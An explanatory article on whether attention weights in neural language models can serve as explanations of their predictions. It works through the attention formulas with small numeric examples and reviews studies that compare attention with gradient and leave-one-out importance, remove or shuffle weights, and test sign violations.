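# Why attention weights are unreliable as explanations of what a model does

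## What is an attention weight, and why is it read as an explanation?

An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the share of one part of an input in a weighted average that a neural network computes. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a vector for each, and averages these vectors at many points in its computation. The weights in each average sum to 1. They are easy to display as a heatmap, which colours each word by its weight and seems to show which words led to the answer. For image models, the heatmap colours regions of a photograph.

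Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights can be read as explanations. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on models for text classification, question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), and concluded that standard attention modules should not be treated as explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what one means by an explanation, and that a fair test has to take the whole model into account.

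### From hidden states to weights

A token's hidden state is the vector that represents it inside a network. This vector can also contain information about other tokens. In "the film was not good", the hidden state at "good" may well reflect the "not", because earlier steps of the computation have already passed information between positions.

From the hidden states the network computes three further kinds of vector, using matrices that it learned in training. The position that is collecting information has a query. Each position that can supply information has a key and a value. The match between query and key fixes the weight, and the value is what goes into the mixture. In the form that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced under the name scaled dot-product attention, the calculation for one query *q* runs in three steps:

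$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}} \qquad\quad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} \qquad\quad o = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the attention score of token *i*. It is the dot product of the query with that token's key (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add the products), divided by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in each vector. The middle formula is the softmax function, which turns the scores into attention weights $\alpha_i$, all positive and summing to 1. The output *o* is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

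Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because they suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients are extremely small, which hampers training. If the entries of the query and key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so without the division, vectors with more entries tend to produce scores of larger magnitude.

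In a small worked example, the query and key vectors have four entries, so $\sqrt{d_k}$ is 2. The query is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the three tokens have the keys (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0).

| Token | Dot product | Score | e to the power of the score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 1) |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |

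The three exponentials add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The output is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1), or about (0.76, 0.33).

The softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so even a token whose key does not match the query at all enters the mixture. Each weight is also a share rather than an absolute amount. If the third token's score rises from 0 to 2 and the other two scores stay the same, the first token's weight drops from 0.67 to 0.42, although its own query–key match has not changed.

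### One attention layer, or many

The experiments of 2019 mostly concerned a kind of model that is simple by present standards. A recurrent network, usually an LSTM (long short-term memory network), reads the text token by token and updates a hidden state as it goes; a second one reads from the end backwards, and the two together give one hidden state per token. This part of the model is the encoder. A single attention layer then takes the weighted average of the hidden states, and an output layer turns the average into a prediction:

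$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state at token *t*, $\theta$ holds the parameters of the output layer and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. The hidden state serves as both key and value. Jain and Wallace computed the scores in two ways, by the scaled dot product and by an older "additive" method in which a small neural network compares hidden state and query, and found generally comparable results.

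A heatmap looks natural in this setting because each token has one weight and only the output layer comes after the weighted average. In one of the datasets, IMDb film reviews average 179 tokens. A review of that length yields 179 weights, and a single coloured copy of the text can show them all.

The transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues proposed and which has since largely displaced recurrent networks in leading language models, has many sets of attention weights rather than one. It passes information between positions by attention alone, without recurrence. Each position has its own query, so a text of *n* tokens gives *n* × *n* weights if every position can draw on all the others. Each layer computes several such sets in parallel, one for each attention head, and each head has its own learned matrices for queries, keys and values. The layer joins the heads' outputs, multiplies them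 by another matrix, and adds the result to the layer's input vector through a residual connection. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately, also with a residual connection, and the result goes to the next layer.

The original transformer, built for translation, had 48 attention heads in the half that reads the source text, arranged in six layers of eight. For a text as long as the average IMDb review, these heads would produce about 1.5 million weights, while the recurrent classifier produces 179. No word has a single weight for the answer, so making one heatmap requires picking a head or averaging over many. *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI* (2025), for example, averages the weights from all layers of a language model into one vector per input and treats the distance between two models' vectors as a sign of how similarly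 they reason. A result on recurrent classifiers, favourable or not, has to be tested again before it can be applied to a transformer.

### Where the explanatory reading came from

People have read attention weights as explanations since attention was introduced. Early neural translation systems compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector and did badly on long sentences. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) instead let the system compute a new weighted sum of the source sentence's hidden states for each word of the translation. With both systems trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the English-to-French score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, rose from 17.82 to 26.75.

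Translation researchers already asked which source word each target word comes from, a relation they call word alignment, and the new weights fitted that idea. Bahdanau and colleagues treated each weight as the probability that a French word was a translation of an English word, and wrote that it reflected the importance of the corresponding hidden state in generating the next word. They printed the weights as grey-scale grids. In one grid, where "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne", the weight for "zone" falls on "Area", and the weights for "économique" and "européenne" fall on "Economic" and "European". In another, the weights for the article in "l'homme" fall on both "the" and "man", which makes sense because French needs the following noun to choose between *le*, *la*, *les* and *l'*.

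These pictures are persuasive because anyone who knows both languages can check them. But the weights apply to hidden states, which Bahdanau and colleagues designed to summarise the words before and after each position as well as the word at it. A bright cell in the column for "Area" therefore means that a vector centred on "Area" received a large share of the weight, and that vector also contains information about the neighbouring words.

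This reading spread from translation to images. In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) built a caption generator that assigns weights to locations in a photograph for every word it writes. In the variant that averages over locations, they described the weight as the relative importance of a location in the blend. They listed being able to visualise what the model "sees" as an advantage of attention, and they printed maps of the weights beside wrong captions to give an intuition for the mistakes. The vocabulary probably encouraged people to read the weights as explanations. Xu and colleagues introduced the mechanism by comparing it with human vision, and a reader who has heard that a network "attends" to a frisbee can easily conclude that the frisbee is why it wrote "frisbee".

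Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) made a more careful claim in medicine, where the stakes were higher. In *RETAIN*, they predicted heart failure from the health records of about 263,000 patients with about 14 million visits. They held that an ordinary attention layer on top of a recurrent network is hard to interpret because recurrence feeds past information into the hidden states. So they used recurrence only to compute the weights, and represented each visit by a simple linear transformation of its recorded codes. In that design, they said, the largest weights identify the visits that contributed to the prediction. Even there, the weight shows a doctor which visit was influential but not why. To find the contribution of a single diagnosis or drug, they had to multiply the visit's weight by a second set of weights, the learned vector for the medical code and the parameters of the output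 layer.

Later papers used the heatmaps without that caution. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned more interpretable models as a possible side benefit of the transformer, and noted that many heads seemed to follow the grammar or meaning of the sentence. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) still calls the weights a direct indication of what the model finds most important, though it later reports the controversy and urges extreme care.

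Reading attention weights as an explanation assumes, as Jain and Wallace put it, that inputs with high weights are responsible for the model's output. Their example is a scathing film review that a classifier marks as negative, with a predicted score of 0.01 on a scale where 1 is fully positive. The heatmap highlights the word "waste", and someone who reads it as an explanation would conclude that "waste" is largely why the model called the review negative. This implies that tokens with higher weights mattered more than tokens with lower ones, and that the output would have been different had the model put its weight elsewhere. Both claims concern a single decision, so they belong to what Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) call a local explanation in *Is Attention Explanation?*, an overview of the debate. A global explanation would describe the model's behaviour as a whole. Finding a head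 that reliably links verbs to their objects may tell us something global about a model without explaining why it classified one particular review as negative.

### What it takes to test the reading

An explanation can fail in two ways, and much confusion in this literature comes from conflating them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction, from plausibility, how convincing the explanation is to people. If a model rejects a loan application because of the postcode, but the accompanying heatmap highlights the applicant's debts, the heatmap is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that such an explanation may be the worst case for a judge who sees a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the explanation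 beside it to be the model's actual reasoning.

They also describe an imaginary system whose heatmaps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the nicer-looking heatmaps go with the correct answers, but no heatmap would contain any information about how the model decided. Neither users' approval nor their improved performance can therefore establish faithfulness. The early evidence for attention was weak by that standard, because Bahdanau and colleagues reported that their alignments agreed well with intuition, which is a finding about plausibility.

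Faithfulness is much harder to measure, since nobody has an independent record of the model's reasoning to compare against. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers therefore use proxies based on different assumptions, and conclusions about faithfulness can vary between tasks and models. The main proxies in the attention debate are two importance measures, which give every input token a number for its influence on the output.

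Leave-one-out removes one token, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. If a classifier gives "not a good film" a 0.10 probability of being positive and "a good film" 0.90, then "not" has an importance of 0.80. The method is easy to understand, but it can underrate words with similar meanings. In "an awful, terrible film", deleting either adjective may change almost nothing because the other is still there.

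Gradient-based importance measures how fast the output changes with a small change in a token's vector. If changing one entry in the vector for "good" by 0.01 moves the output by 0.005, the gradient is 0.5. If the same change to the vector for "film" moves the output by 0.0001, the gradient is 0.01, so "good" counts as more important. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed while computing gradients, so their figures exclude any effect a token has by changing those weights. They regarded both measures as having a clear meaning, but not as the truth about a model. If attention weights also track importance, they should match these measures to some degree.

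Jain and Wallace compared two rankings of the same tokens using the Kendall rank correlation, τ. It is the number of token pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0, and reversed ones −1. If attention ranks three tokens A, B, C and leave-one-out ranks them A, C, B, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. All pairs count equally, including pairs of words that hardly matter.

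Other experiments change the attention weights and watch the prediction. For these one needs a distance between the old prediction and the new one, and another between the old weights and the new ones. Jain and Wallace and, after them, Wiegreffe and Pinter used total variation distance for predictions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i |\hat{y}_{1i} - \hat{y}_{2i}|$$

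Total variation distance runs from 0 to 1. If a classifier's output changes from 90 per cent positive and 10 per cent negative to 70 and 30, the distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2), or 0.2. The importance of 0.80 for "not" above is also a total variation distance.

For two sets of attention weights they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}[\alpha_1 \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}[\alpha_2 \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}], \qquad \bar{\alpha} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)$$

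KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_i p_i \ln (p_i/q_i)$, so the formula measures how far each set of weights lies from the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, when no token has weight in both sets, for instance when one set puts all its weight on the first token and the other puts all of it on the second. Reversing the weights of the three-token example, from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, gives about 0.25. A large Jensen–Shannon divergence with a tiny total variation distance is a problem for reading the weights as an explanation, because two very different heatmaps then go with practically the same prediction.

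Attention weights are unreliable as explanations for three reasons. First, the network computes them afresh for each input, from hidden states that may already blend several tokens. A weight therefore does not show what a word contributes in general, and it may reflect information from words other than the one highlighted. Second, how well the weights agree with other evidence of importance varies with the task and the type of model, so agreement in one setting does not guarantee agreement in another. Third, a weight is one factor in a long computation. The network multiplies it by a value vector, which may be large or close to zero, then passes the result through other heads, layers and residual connections before producing an output.

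## Do the highest weights mark the inputs that mattered most?

If attention weights explain a prediction, the words with the highest weights should also rank high on other measures of importance, and removing those words from the computation should change the output more than removing others. Researchers tested both expectations in 2019. The results were poor, and they started an argument about whether the tests were sound.

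### Comparing attention with gradients and leave-one-out

Jain and Wallace trained recurrent models with a single attention layer on twelve datasets. Seven require choosing between two labels. The models had to separate positive from negative film reviews (IMDb and the single-sentence SST), tweets that mention a harmful drug reaction from tweets that do not, baseball posts from hockey posts (20 Newsgroups), and business news from world news (AG News). They also had to determine from hospital discharge summaries whether a patient had diabetes, and whether a patient's anaemia was acute or chronic. Four datasets test question answering, one with CNN news articles and three with bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles with a vocabulary of 40 words. The last, SNLI, tests natural language inference.

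For each test input, Jain and Wallace ranked the words by attention weight, by gradient and by leave-one-out. They calculated Kendall's τ between the attention ranking and each of the other two, and averaged the results over the inputs. The table shows the averages from the second version of their paper. If a cell has several figures, each is for a different label.

| Dataset | Average length in tokens | τ with gradients | τ with leave-one-out | Share of inputs with a significant gradient correlation |
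|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.59 / 0.58 |
| IMDb | 179 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
| Drug reaction tweets | 20 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.29 / 0.40 | 0.74 / 0.77 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.31 / 0.48 |
| AG News | 36 | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.93 / 0.81 |
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Anaemia | 2,188 | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.42 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
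| CNN | 761 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| bAbI, task 1 | 8 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| bAbI, task 2 | 67 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| bAbI, task 3 | 421 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| SNLI | 14 | 0.36 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.44 / 0.43 / 0.44 | 0.46 / 0.57 / 0.52 |

If no words tie, a τ of 0.4 means that two rankings put 70 per cent of word pairs in the same order. A τ of 0.1 means 55 per cent, barely better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. The 20 Newsgroups result is the most striking because the classifier was very good at its task (its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.94), yet its attention weights had almost no relation to either measure of importance.

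The last column shows a statistically significant correlation for nearly all IMDb reviews but only about six in ten SST sentences, although the average correlation is slightly higher on SST. This is because the reviews are longer. A 19-word sentence has 171 pairs of words to compare and a 179-word review has 15,931, so a weak relation is much easier to detect in the review. The relation is still weak, with a τ of 0.29 between attention weights and gradients for the scathing film review in which the heatmap highlights "waste".

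The low figures may be partly due to Kendall's τ, which counts pairs of unimportant words as much as any others, even though their order is close to random. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this shortcoming, and in their May 2019 revision they also measured how well gradients and leave-one-out agree with each other. Irrelevant words should add just as much noise to that comparison, but the two measures generally agreed with each other considerably better than attention agreed with either. The only exception was attention's agreement with leave-one-out on SNLI. Attention also agreed better with both measures when the model had a simpler encoder, which noise alone would not explain.

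The revision still concluded that the correlation is weak for recurrent models, but it noted that there is no objective threshold for how strong the correlation must be for a heatmap to count as reliable. It also did not rule out that attention agrees with the other measures about the few most important words, and most readers of a heatmap only want to know which words those are.

### Removing the largest weight

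A more direct way to test whether the largest weight matters is to remove it, which Serrano and Smith (2019) did in *Is Attention Interpretable?* Their standard for attention was lower than Jain and Wallace's, because they ignored how the encoder mixes words and tested only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that enter the attention layer.

They reported most of their results for a hierarchical attention network, a classifier with two attention layers. The first layer combines the words of each sentence into a sentence vector, and the second combines those vectors into one for the whole document. The experiment examined the second layer, where each weight belongs to a sentence. The models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp.

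Serrano and Smith first ran the model and noted its decision. Then they set the largest attention weight to zero and renormalised the others, dividing them by their sum so that they added up to 1 again. With weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, removing the first leaves 0.73 and 0.27. Without renormalising, the document vector would shrink towards zero in a way that never happens in training, and the shrinking might change the decision even if the missing sentence didn't. They ran the output layer on the new average and checked whether the decision had changed. Finally, they repeated the procedure with a randomly chosen sentence instead of the one with the largest weight.

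| Dataset | Only removing the largest weight changed the decision | Only removing the random one did | Both did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 89.6% |
| IMDb | 12.2% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 84.2% |
| Amazon | 7.6% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 8.9% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 87.7% |

These figures give some support to the defenders of attention, because the largest weight is clearly a better guide than a random pick. When only one of the two removals changed the decision, it was the removal of the largest weight in about 87 per cent of cases on Yahoo Answers and about 74 per cent on Amazon. But removing the largest weight left the decision unchanged in roughly nine cases out of ten, which someone looking at the heatmap would not have expected.

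Redundancy probably accounts for part of this. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which could identify the topic, so removing one changes nothing even if the model used it. Serrano and Smith offered this explanation but still found the numbers surprising, because these models typically spread their attention over ten sentences or fewer.

Whether the decision changes is also a coarse measure, so they measured how far each removal shifted the model's output probabilities. Removing the largest weight nearly always shifted them more than removing a random one. In the exceptions, the two weights were usually close to each other. But even when the largest weight exceeded the random one by as much as 0.4, many of the differences in effect were close to zero. So the gap between two weights is a poor guide to the gap in their inputs' importance.

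### How many items have to go?

Removing several items at once deals with redundancy better than removing one. Serrano and Smith ranked the items by attention weight and removed them from the top down until the decision changed. If the ranking is right, the decision should depend on a small set of items at the top. Suppose a document has five sentences and the decision depends on the one with the third-largest weight. Removing sentences in order of attention weight changes the decision only after the third removal, while a better ranking would put that sentence first.

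Ideally one would compare the result with the smallest set whose removal changes the decision. Finding that set means trying every combination, and a text of 100 words has about 10³⁰. Serrano and Smith therefore compared attention with three other rankings. The first was random. The second used the gradient of the chosen class's probability with respect to each attention weight, which measures how fast that probability changes as the weight changes. The third multiplied this gradient by the weight itself.

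Ranking by attention often required fewer removals than a random order, but in many cases it required far more than either ranking that used gradients. Serrano and Smith tested 16 models that had an encoder. In ten of them, the gradient ranking required fewer removals than attention for more than half of the test inputs. In all 16, the test inputs where the gradient ranking required fewer removals outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight often improved the ranking slightly, so the weights add only a little information beyond the gradient.

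In many models, Serrano and Smith had to remove a surprisingly large share of the items before the decision changed, whichever ranking they used. This was most noticeable in models that apply attention directly to all the words of a text, usually several hundred. A softmax tends to give a few words high weights and the rest tiny ones, so the heatmap suggests that a few words explain the decision. In many cases, however, the decision changed only after Serrano and Smith had also removed many of the words with tiny weights.

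Their experiments covered text classification with the older additive form of attention. They warned that the results might not hold for transformers or for tasks such as translation, where almost any change to the input can alter the output.

### Are the yardsticks any good?

A low correlation between attention and gradients counts against attention only if gradients are right, or at least closer to right. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, challenged that assumption by holding newer importance measures to the standard that attention had failed. They chose five:

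- LIME alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs.
- Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one.
- DeepLIFT compares the activations inside the network with those for a reference input.
- Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are two ways of approximating SHAP, a method for dividing a prediction among the inputs. The first builds on integrated gradients and the second on DeepLIFT.

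They applied these measures to a recurrent model of the kind Jain and Wallace had used and to DistilBERT, a small transformer. The tasks were sentiment classification, natural language inference and recognising duplicate questions. A transformer has many sets of weights, so they used attention rollout, which combines the weights of successive layers into one number per token.

Over all models and tasks, the importance measures had an average τ of 0.22 with each other and 0.17 with attention. For the recurrent model, the figures were 0.35 with each other and 0.18 with attention. For DistilBERT, a transformer, they were 0.09 and 0.16. Attention therefore agreed with the importance measures better than they agreed with each other on DistilBERT, so anyone who rejects attention for its low correlation would have to reject those measures too.

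The follow-up paper, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* by Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), reports a correlation of only 0.04 between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP on DistilBERT with the SST data, although both are supposed to approximate the same quantity. A measure's settings also made a difference. LIME used 250 altered copies of each text in the 2021 paper and 1,000 in the 2022 paper. For the recurrent model, its correlation with integrated gradients rose from 0.25 to 0.65 on IMDb and fell from 0.62 to 0.50 on SST.

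One example supports the complaint that τ is too strict. For the sentence "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial", the heatmaps from the six methods look fairly similar, and nearly all highlight "technically", but the average τ between the methods is 0.01. Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop judging attention by rank correlation. They also doubted that every prediction has a single correct ranking, since several rankings might each capture part of what the model does.

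*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) raised a related objection to removal tests. These tests remove the words that a method ranks highest and record the change in the output, which is itself another way of measuring importance. If the test removes a single word, it is the same as leave-one-out. A good score then shows that the two measures give similar results, but neither is necessarily faithful to the model.

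They demonstrated the problem by applying three importance measures, leave-one-out, input marginalisation and HEDGE, to a BERT sentiment classifier. Input marginalisation replaces a word with others that a language model considers likely in that position. HEDGE replaces the rest of the sentence with padding and measures the effect of the words that remain. The first two columns below show how far the predicted probability fell after the top-ranked fifth of the words were changed. The third comes from a version of the test that Ju and colleagues designed to suit HEDGE, in which they padded the words that a measure ranked as unimportant. Higher is better in every column.

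| Measure | Test deletes words | Test replaces words | Test pads unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Input marginalisation | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each measure scores best when the test alters the text in the same way the measure does. Ju and colleagues did not include attention, but the same problem applies to any removal test of attention. For instance, the gradient that Serrano and Smith used estimates what happens when an attention weight changes, and their test changes attention weights, so gradients should do well on it.

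Neely and colleagues suggested that people should instead try several methods and judge which explanations match their intuition in each case. This replaces a doubtful test of faithfulness with a test of plausibility, which a faithful explanation can fail. Ju and colleagues, for example, trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a text and then blanked out the questions. The model gave the same answer in 64 per cent of cases. A faithful explanation of many of those answers would largely leave out the question, and a human judge would probably reject it as absurd.

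### What survives the criticism

The argument from correlation mostly fails for transformers. When importance measures correlate with each other at only 0.09, a low correlation between attention and one of those measures doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

Recurrent models are different, at least on simple tasks. Neely and colleagues (2022) found that on IMDb, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, while attention had a correlation of 0.22 with integrated gradients and 0.25 with DeepLIFT. On SST, the two measures had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, and attention's correlations with them were 0.11 and 0.14. The measures may share a bias, since both compare the input with a reference. But noise in τ cannot be the main reason for attention's low figures, because the same noise did not prevent the two measures from agreeing. Attention therefore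 disagrees with importance measures even in models simple enough for those measures to agree with each other, which supports Jain and Wallace on the kind of model they studied.

Serrano and Smith's removal experiment also holds up better than a comparison between methods would, because it does not require gradients to be faithful. If removing three sentences changes a decision, and removing sentences in order of attention weight takes eight, then the decision depended on a smaller set, however those three were found. The finding still depends on removing sentences by zeroing their weights and renormalising the rest, and Ju and colleagues would be right to object that another way of removing them might give different sets.

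The weights carry some information about importance in these classifiers, since ranking words by weight worked better than ranking them randomly in most of the tests. On average, a word with a high weight is more likely to matter than a word with a low one. But someone reading the heatmap for a single loan application or medical record needs the top word to be the one that mattered most in that case, and the experiments don't guarantee that it is.

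### The missing sign

Even if attention weights ranked the inputs perfectly by importance, they could not show whether a word counted for or against the model's answer, because they are never negative. Yet most readers of a heatmap infer this from it.

In the simple classifier with one attention layer, the output layer's score for a review is the sum of $\alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t)$ over all tokens, leaving aside any constant term. The sign of each token's contribution comes entirely from $\theta \cdot h_t$, the match between its hidden state and the output layer's parameters. Suppose a review contains the phrases "good service" and "horrible garbage", and each gets a weight of 0.3. If $\theta \cdot h_t$ is 2 for the first and −3 for the second, they contribute 0.6 and −0.9, but the heatmap shows them as equally bright. A reader who knows that the model classified the review as negative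 will attribute the result to "horrible garbage", but that inference comes from the reader's knowledge of English and not from the weights.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this leads to a wrong conclusion. Their test takes the token *x*\* with the largest explanation weight in absolute terms, removes it, and records the change in the model's confidence in its original answer $\hat{y}$:

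$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

A positive $\Delta C$ means the token supported the answer, because confidence fell without it, while a negative $\Delta C$ means the token counted against the answer. A violation occurs when the explanation weight and $\Delta C$ have different signs. For raw attention, this happens whenever removing the most highly weighted token makes the model more confident.

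The experiments covered nine datasets, eight model designs and nine explanation methods. Six of the designs combined attention with recurrent or convolutional networks or with features from image networks. The other two, VisualBERT and LXMERT, were transformers that answer questions about pictures. Each figure is the share of inputs with a violation, so lower is better.

| Explanation | Other attention models | Transformers |
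|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| Raw attention | 0.309 | 0.454 |
| Input × gradient | 0.121 | 0.501 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.095 | 0.419 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.069 | 0.287 |

In the simpler models, the token with the highest attention weight worked against the answer in almost a third of cases. In the transformers it did so in 45 per cent of cases, hardly better than a random explanation. Several gradient methods also did badly on them. The best result on the transformers, 0.212, came from a method that multiplies attention weights by their gradients in all layers and combines the products.

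Liu and colleagues then split the gradient into its sign and its size. On Yelp reviews, raw attention had a violation rate of 0.31. Multiplying each weight by the sign of its gradient keeps the same token at the top but adds a direction, and this lowered the rate to 0.16. Multiplying by the size alone adds no direction but can change the top token, and this lowered the rate to 0.15. Multiplying by both lowered it to 0.02. The missing sign therefore accounts for about half of the violations on this dataset. Attention also tends to put the wrong token first, in the sense that a token with a larger gradient is more likely to have supported the answer.

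The test ignores the size of the change, so a rise in confidence of a thousandth when the token disappears counts as a violation just as much as a rise of a half. The objection from Ju and colleagues also applies. Liu and colleagues tried to limit it by averaging over three ways of removing a token: deleting it, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with a blank.

A violation also does not prove that the token was unimportant, since a word that strongly held the answer back did matter to the model. Liu and colleagues found that with LXMERT, raw attention scored well on ordinary tests of importance while showing violations in about 40 per cent of cases. But a violation does refute the usual reading of the heatmap, that the bright words are the reasons for the answer.

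### Large language models

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the studies in this debate mostly concerned classifiers rather than models that generate text. Newer work on language models does not consistently favour either attention or gradients. *ICE* (2026) compares the two on seven models in six languages. With LFM2 on French text, gradients scored 73.4 per cent for faithfulness and attention scored 59.6. With a Qwen model on German text, attention was slightly ahead, at 82.7 against 80.4. Across languages and for both methods, the scores also depended on how the test altered the input. Ju and colleagues found the same problem with BERT, and it persists in larger models.

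Some researchers no longer treat the weights alone as importance scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) introduces a method that combines gradients with the match between query and key. The method rescales the raw attention scores instead of using the weights, because the softmax concentrates too much weight on a few tokens.

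Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, observe that averaging the attention weights of all heads is an unreliable way to estimate a token's influence on generated text. They remove tokens from the input, record the effects, and use these to learn how much each head's weights should count. Once trained, their method performs about as well as approaches that need many removals for each text, with much less computation. The attention weights of a language model therefore do contain usable information about influence, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues had to measure influence by removing tokens before they could extract it.

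## If different weights give the same prediction, do the original weights explain it?

Suppose three tokens have the values 1, 3 and 2 (single numbers instead of vectors, for simplicity). Attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give an output of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Weights of 0, 0 and 1 also give 2. The two heatmaps highlight entirely different tokens, and their Jensen–Shannon divergence is at its maximum of 0.69. But the rest of the network receives only the number 2, so its prediction is the same in both cases. A softmax cannot produce exact zeros, but weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 also give 2, as do 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98.

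### Shuffling the weights

Jain and Wallace looked for such cases in the recurrent models they had used to compare attention with gradients. For each test input, they computed the hidden states, weights and prediction as usual. Then they randomly shuffled the weights among the tokens and reran only the output layer. They did this 100 times per input and took the median total variation distance between the new predictions and the original one. If one word had a very large weight, shuffling would probably move that weight to a different word, so the prediction ought to change if the original word was responsible for it.

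Jain and Wallace found that shuffling the weights hardly changed the prediction for many inputs, even when the maximum weight was high. For the scathing film review, the median change was 0.006. Shuffling did change the prediction considerably in some cases, including for discharge summaries of patients with diabetes. Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) later shuffled the weights of recurrent models on four kinds of task and, according to Bibal and colleagues, also found little change in the outputs.

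But a small change in probability can hide a larger change inside the model. A two-label classifier converts a score into a probability with a function that flattens out at both ends. Lowering a score of −4.6 by one point changes the probability only from 0.010 to 0.004, while lowering a score of 0 by one point changes it from 0.50 to 0.27. Shuffled weights therefore pass the test more easily when the predicted probability is near 0 or 1, as it was for the scathing review.

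### Searching for the most different heatmap

Random shuffling is unlikely to find the most extreme alternatives, so Jain and Wallace also searched for them directly. For each input they looked for *k* new sets of weights, $\alpha^{(1)}$ to $\alpha^{(k)}$, that were as different as possible from the original weights $\hat\alpha$ but left the prediction almost unchanged:

$$\text{maximise}\;\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{JSD}[\alpha^{(i)}, \hat\alpha] + \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{JSD}[\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha^{(j)}]$$

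$$\text{subject to}\;\; \mathrm{TVD}[\hat y(x, \alpha^{(i)}),\, \hat y(x, \hat\alpha)] \le \epsilon \;\text{ for every } i$$

The first sum rewards distance from the original heatmap. The second rewards distance between the new ones, so that the search does not return *k* near-copies of a single solution. Jain and Wallace set ε, the largest allowed change in the prediction, to 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering. They used a higher limit for question answering because tiny changes to each of many possible answers can add up to a sizeable total. They recorded the solution within the limit that diverged most from the original.

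For many inputs, this divergence was close to its maximum of 0.69. In the scathing review, the search moved the highlight from "waste" to "was", and the predicted score stayed at 0.01. Such alternatives were only slightly harder to find when a single word dominated the original heatmap.

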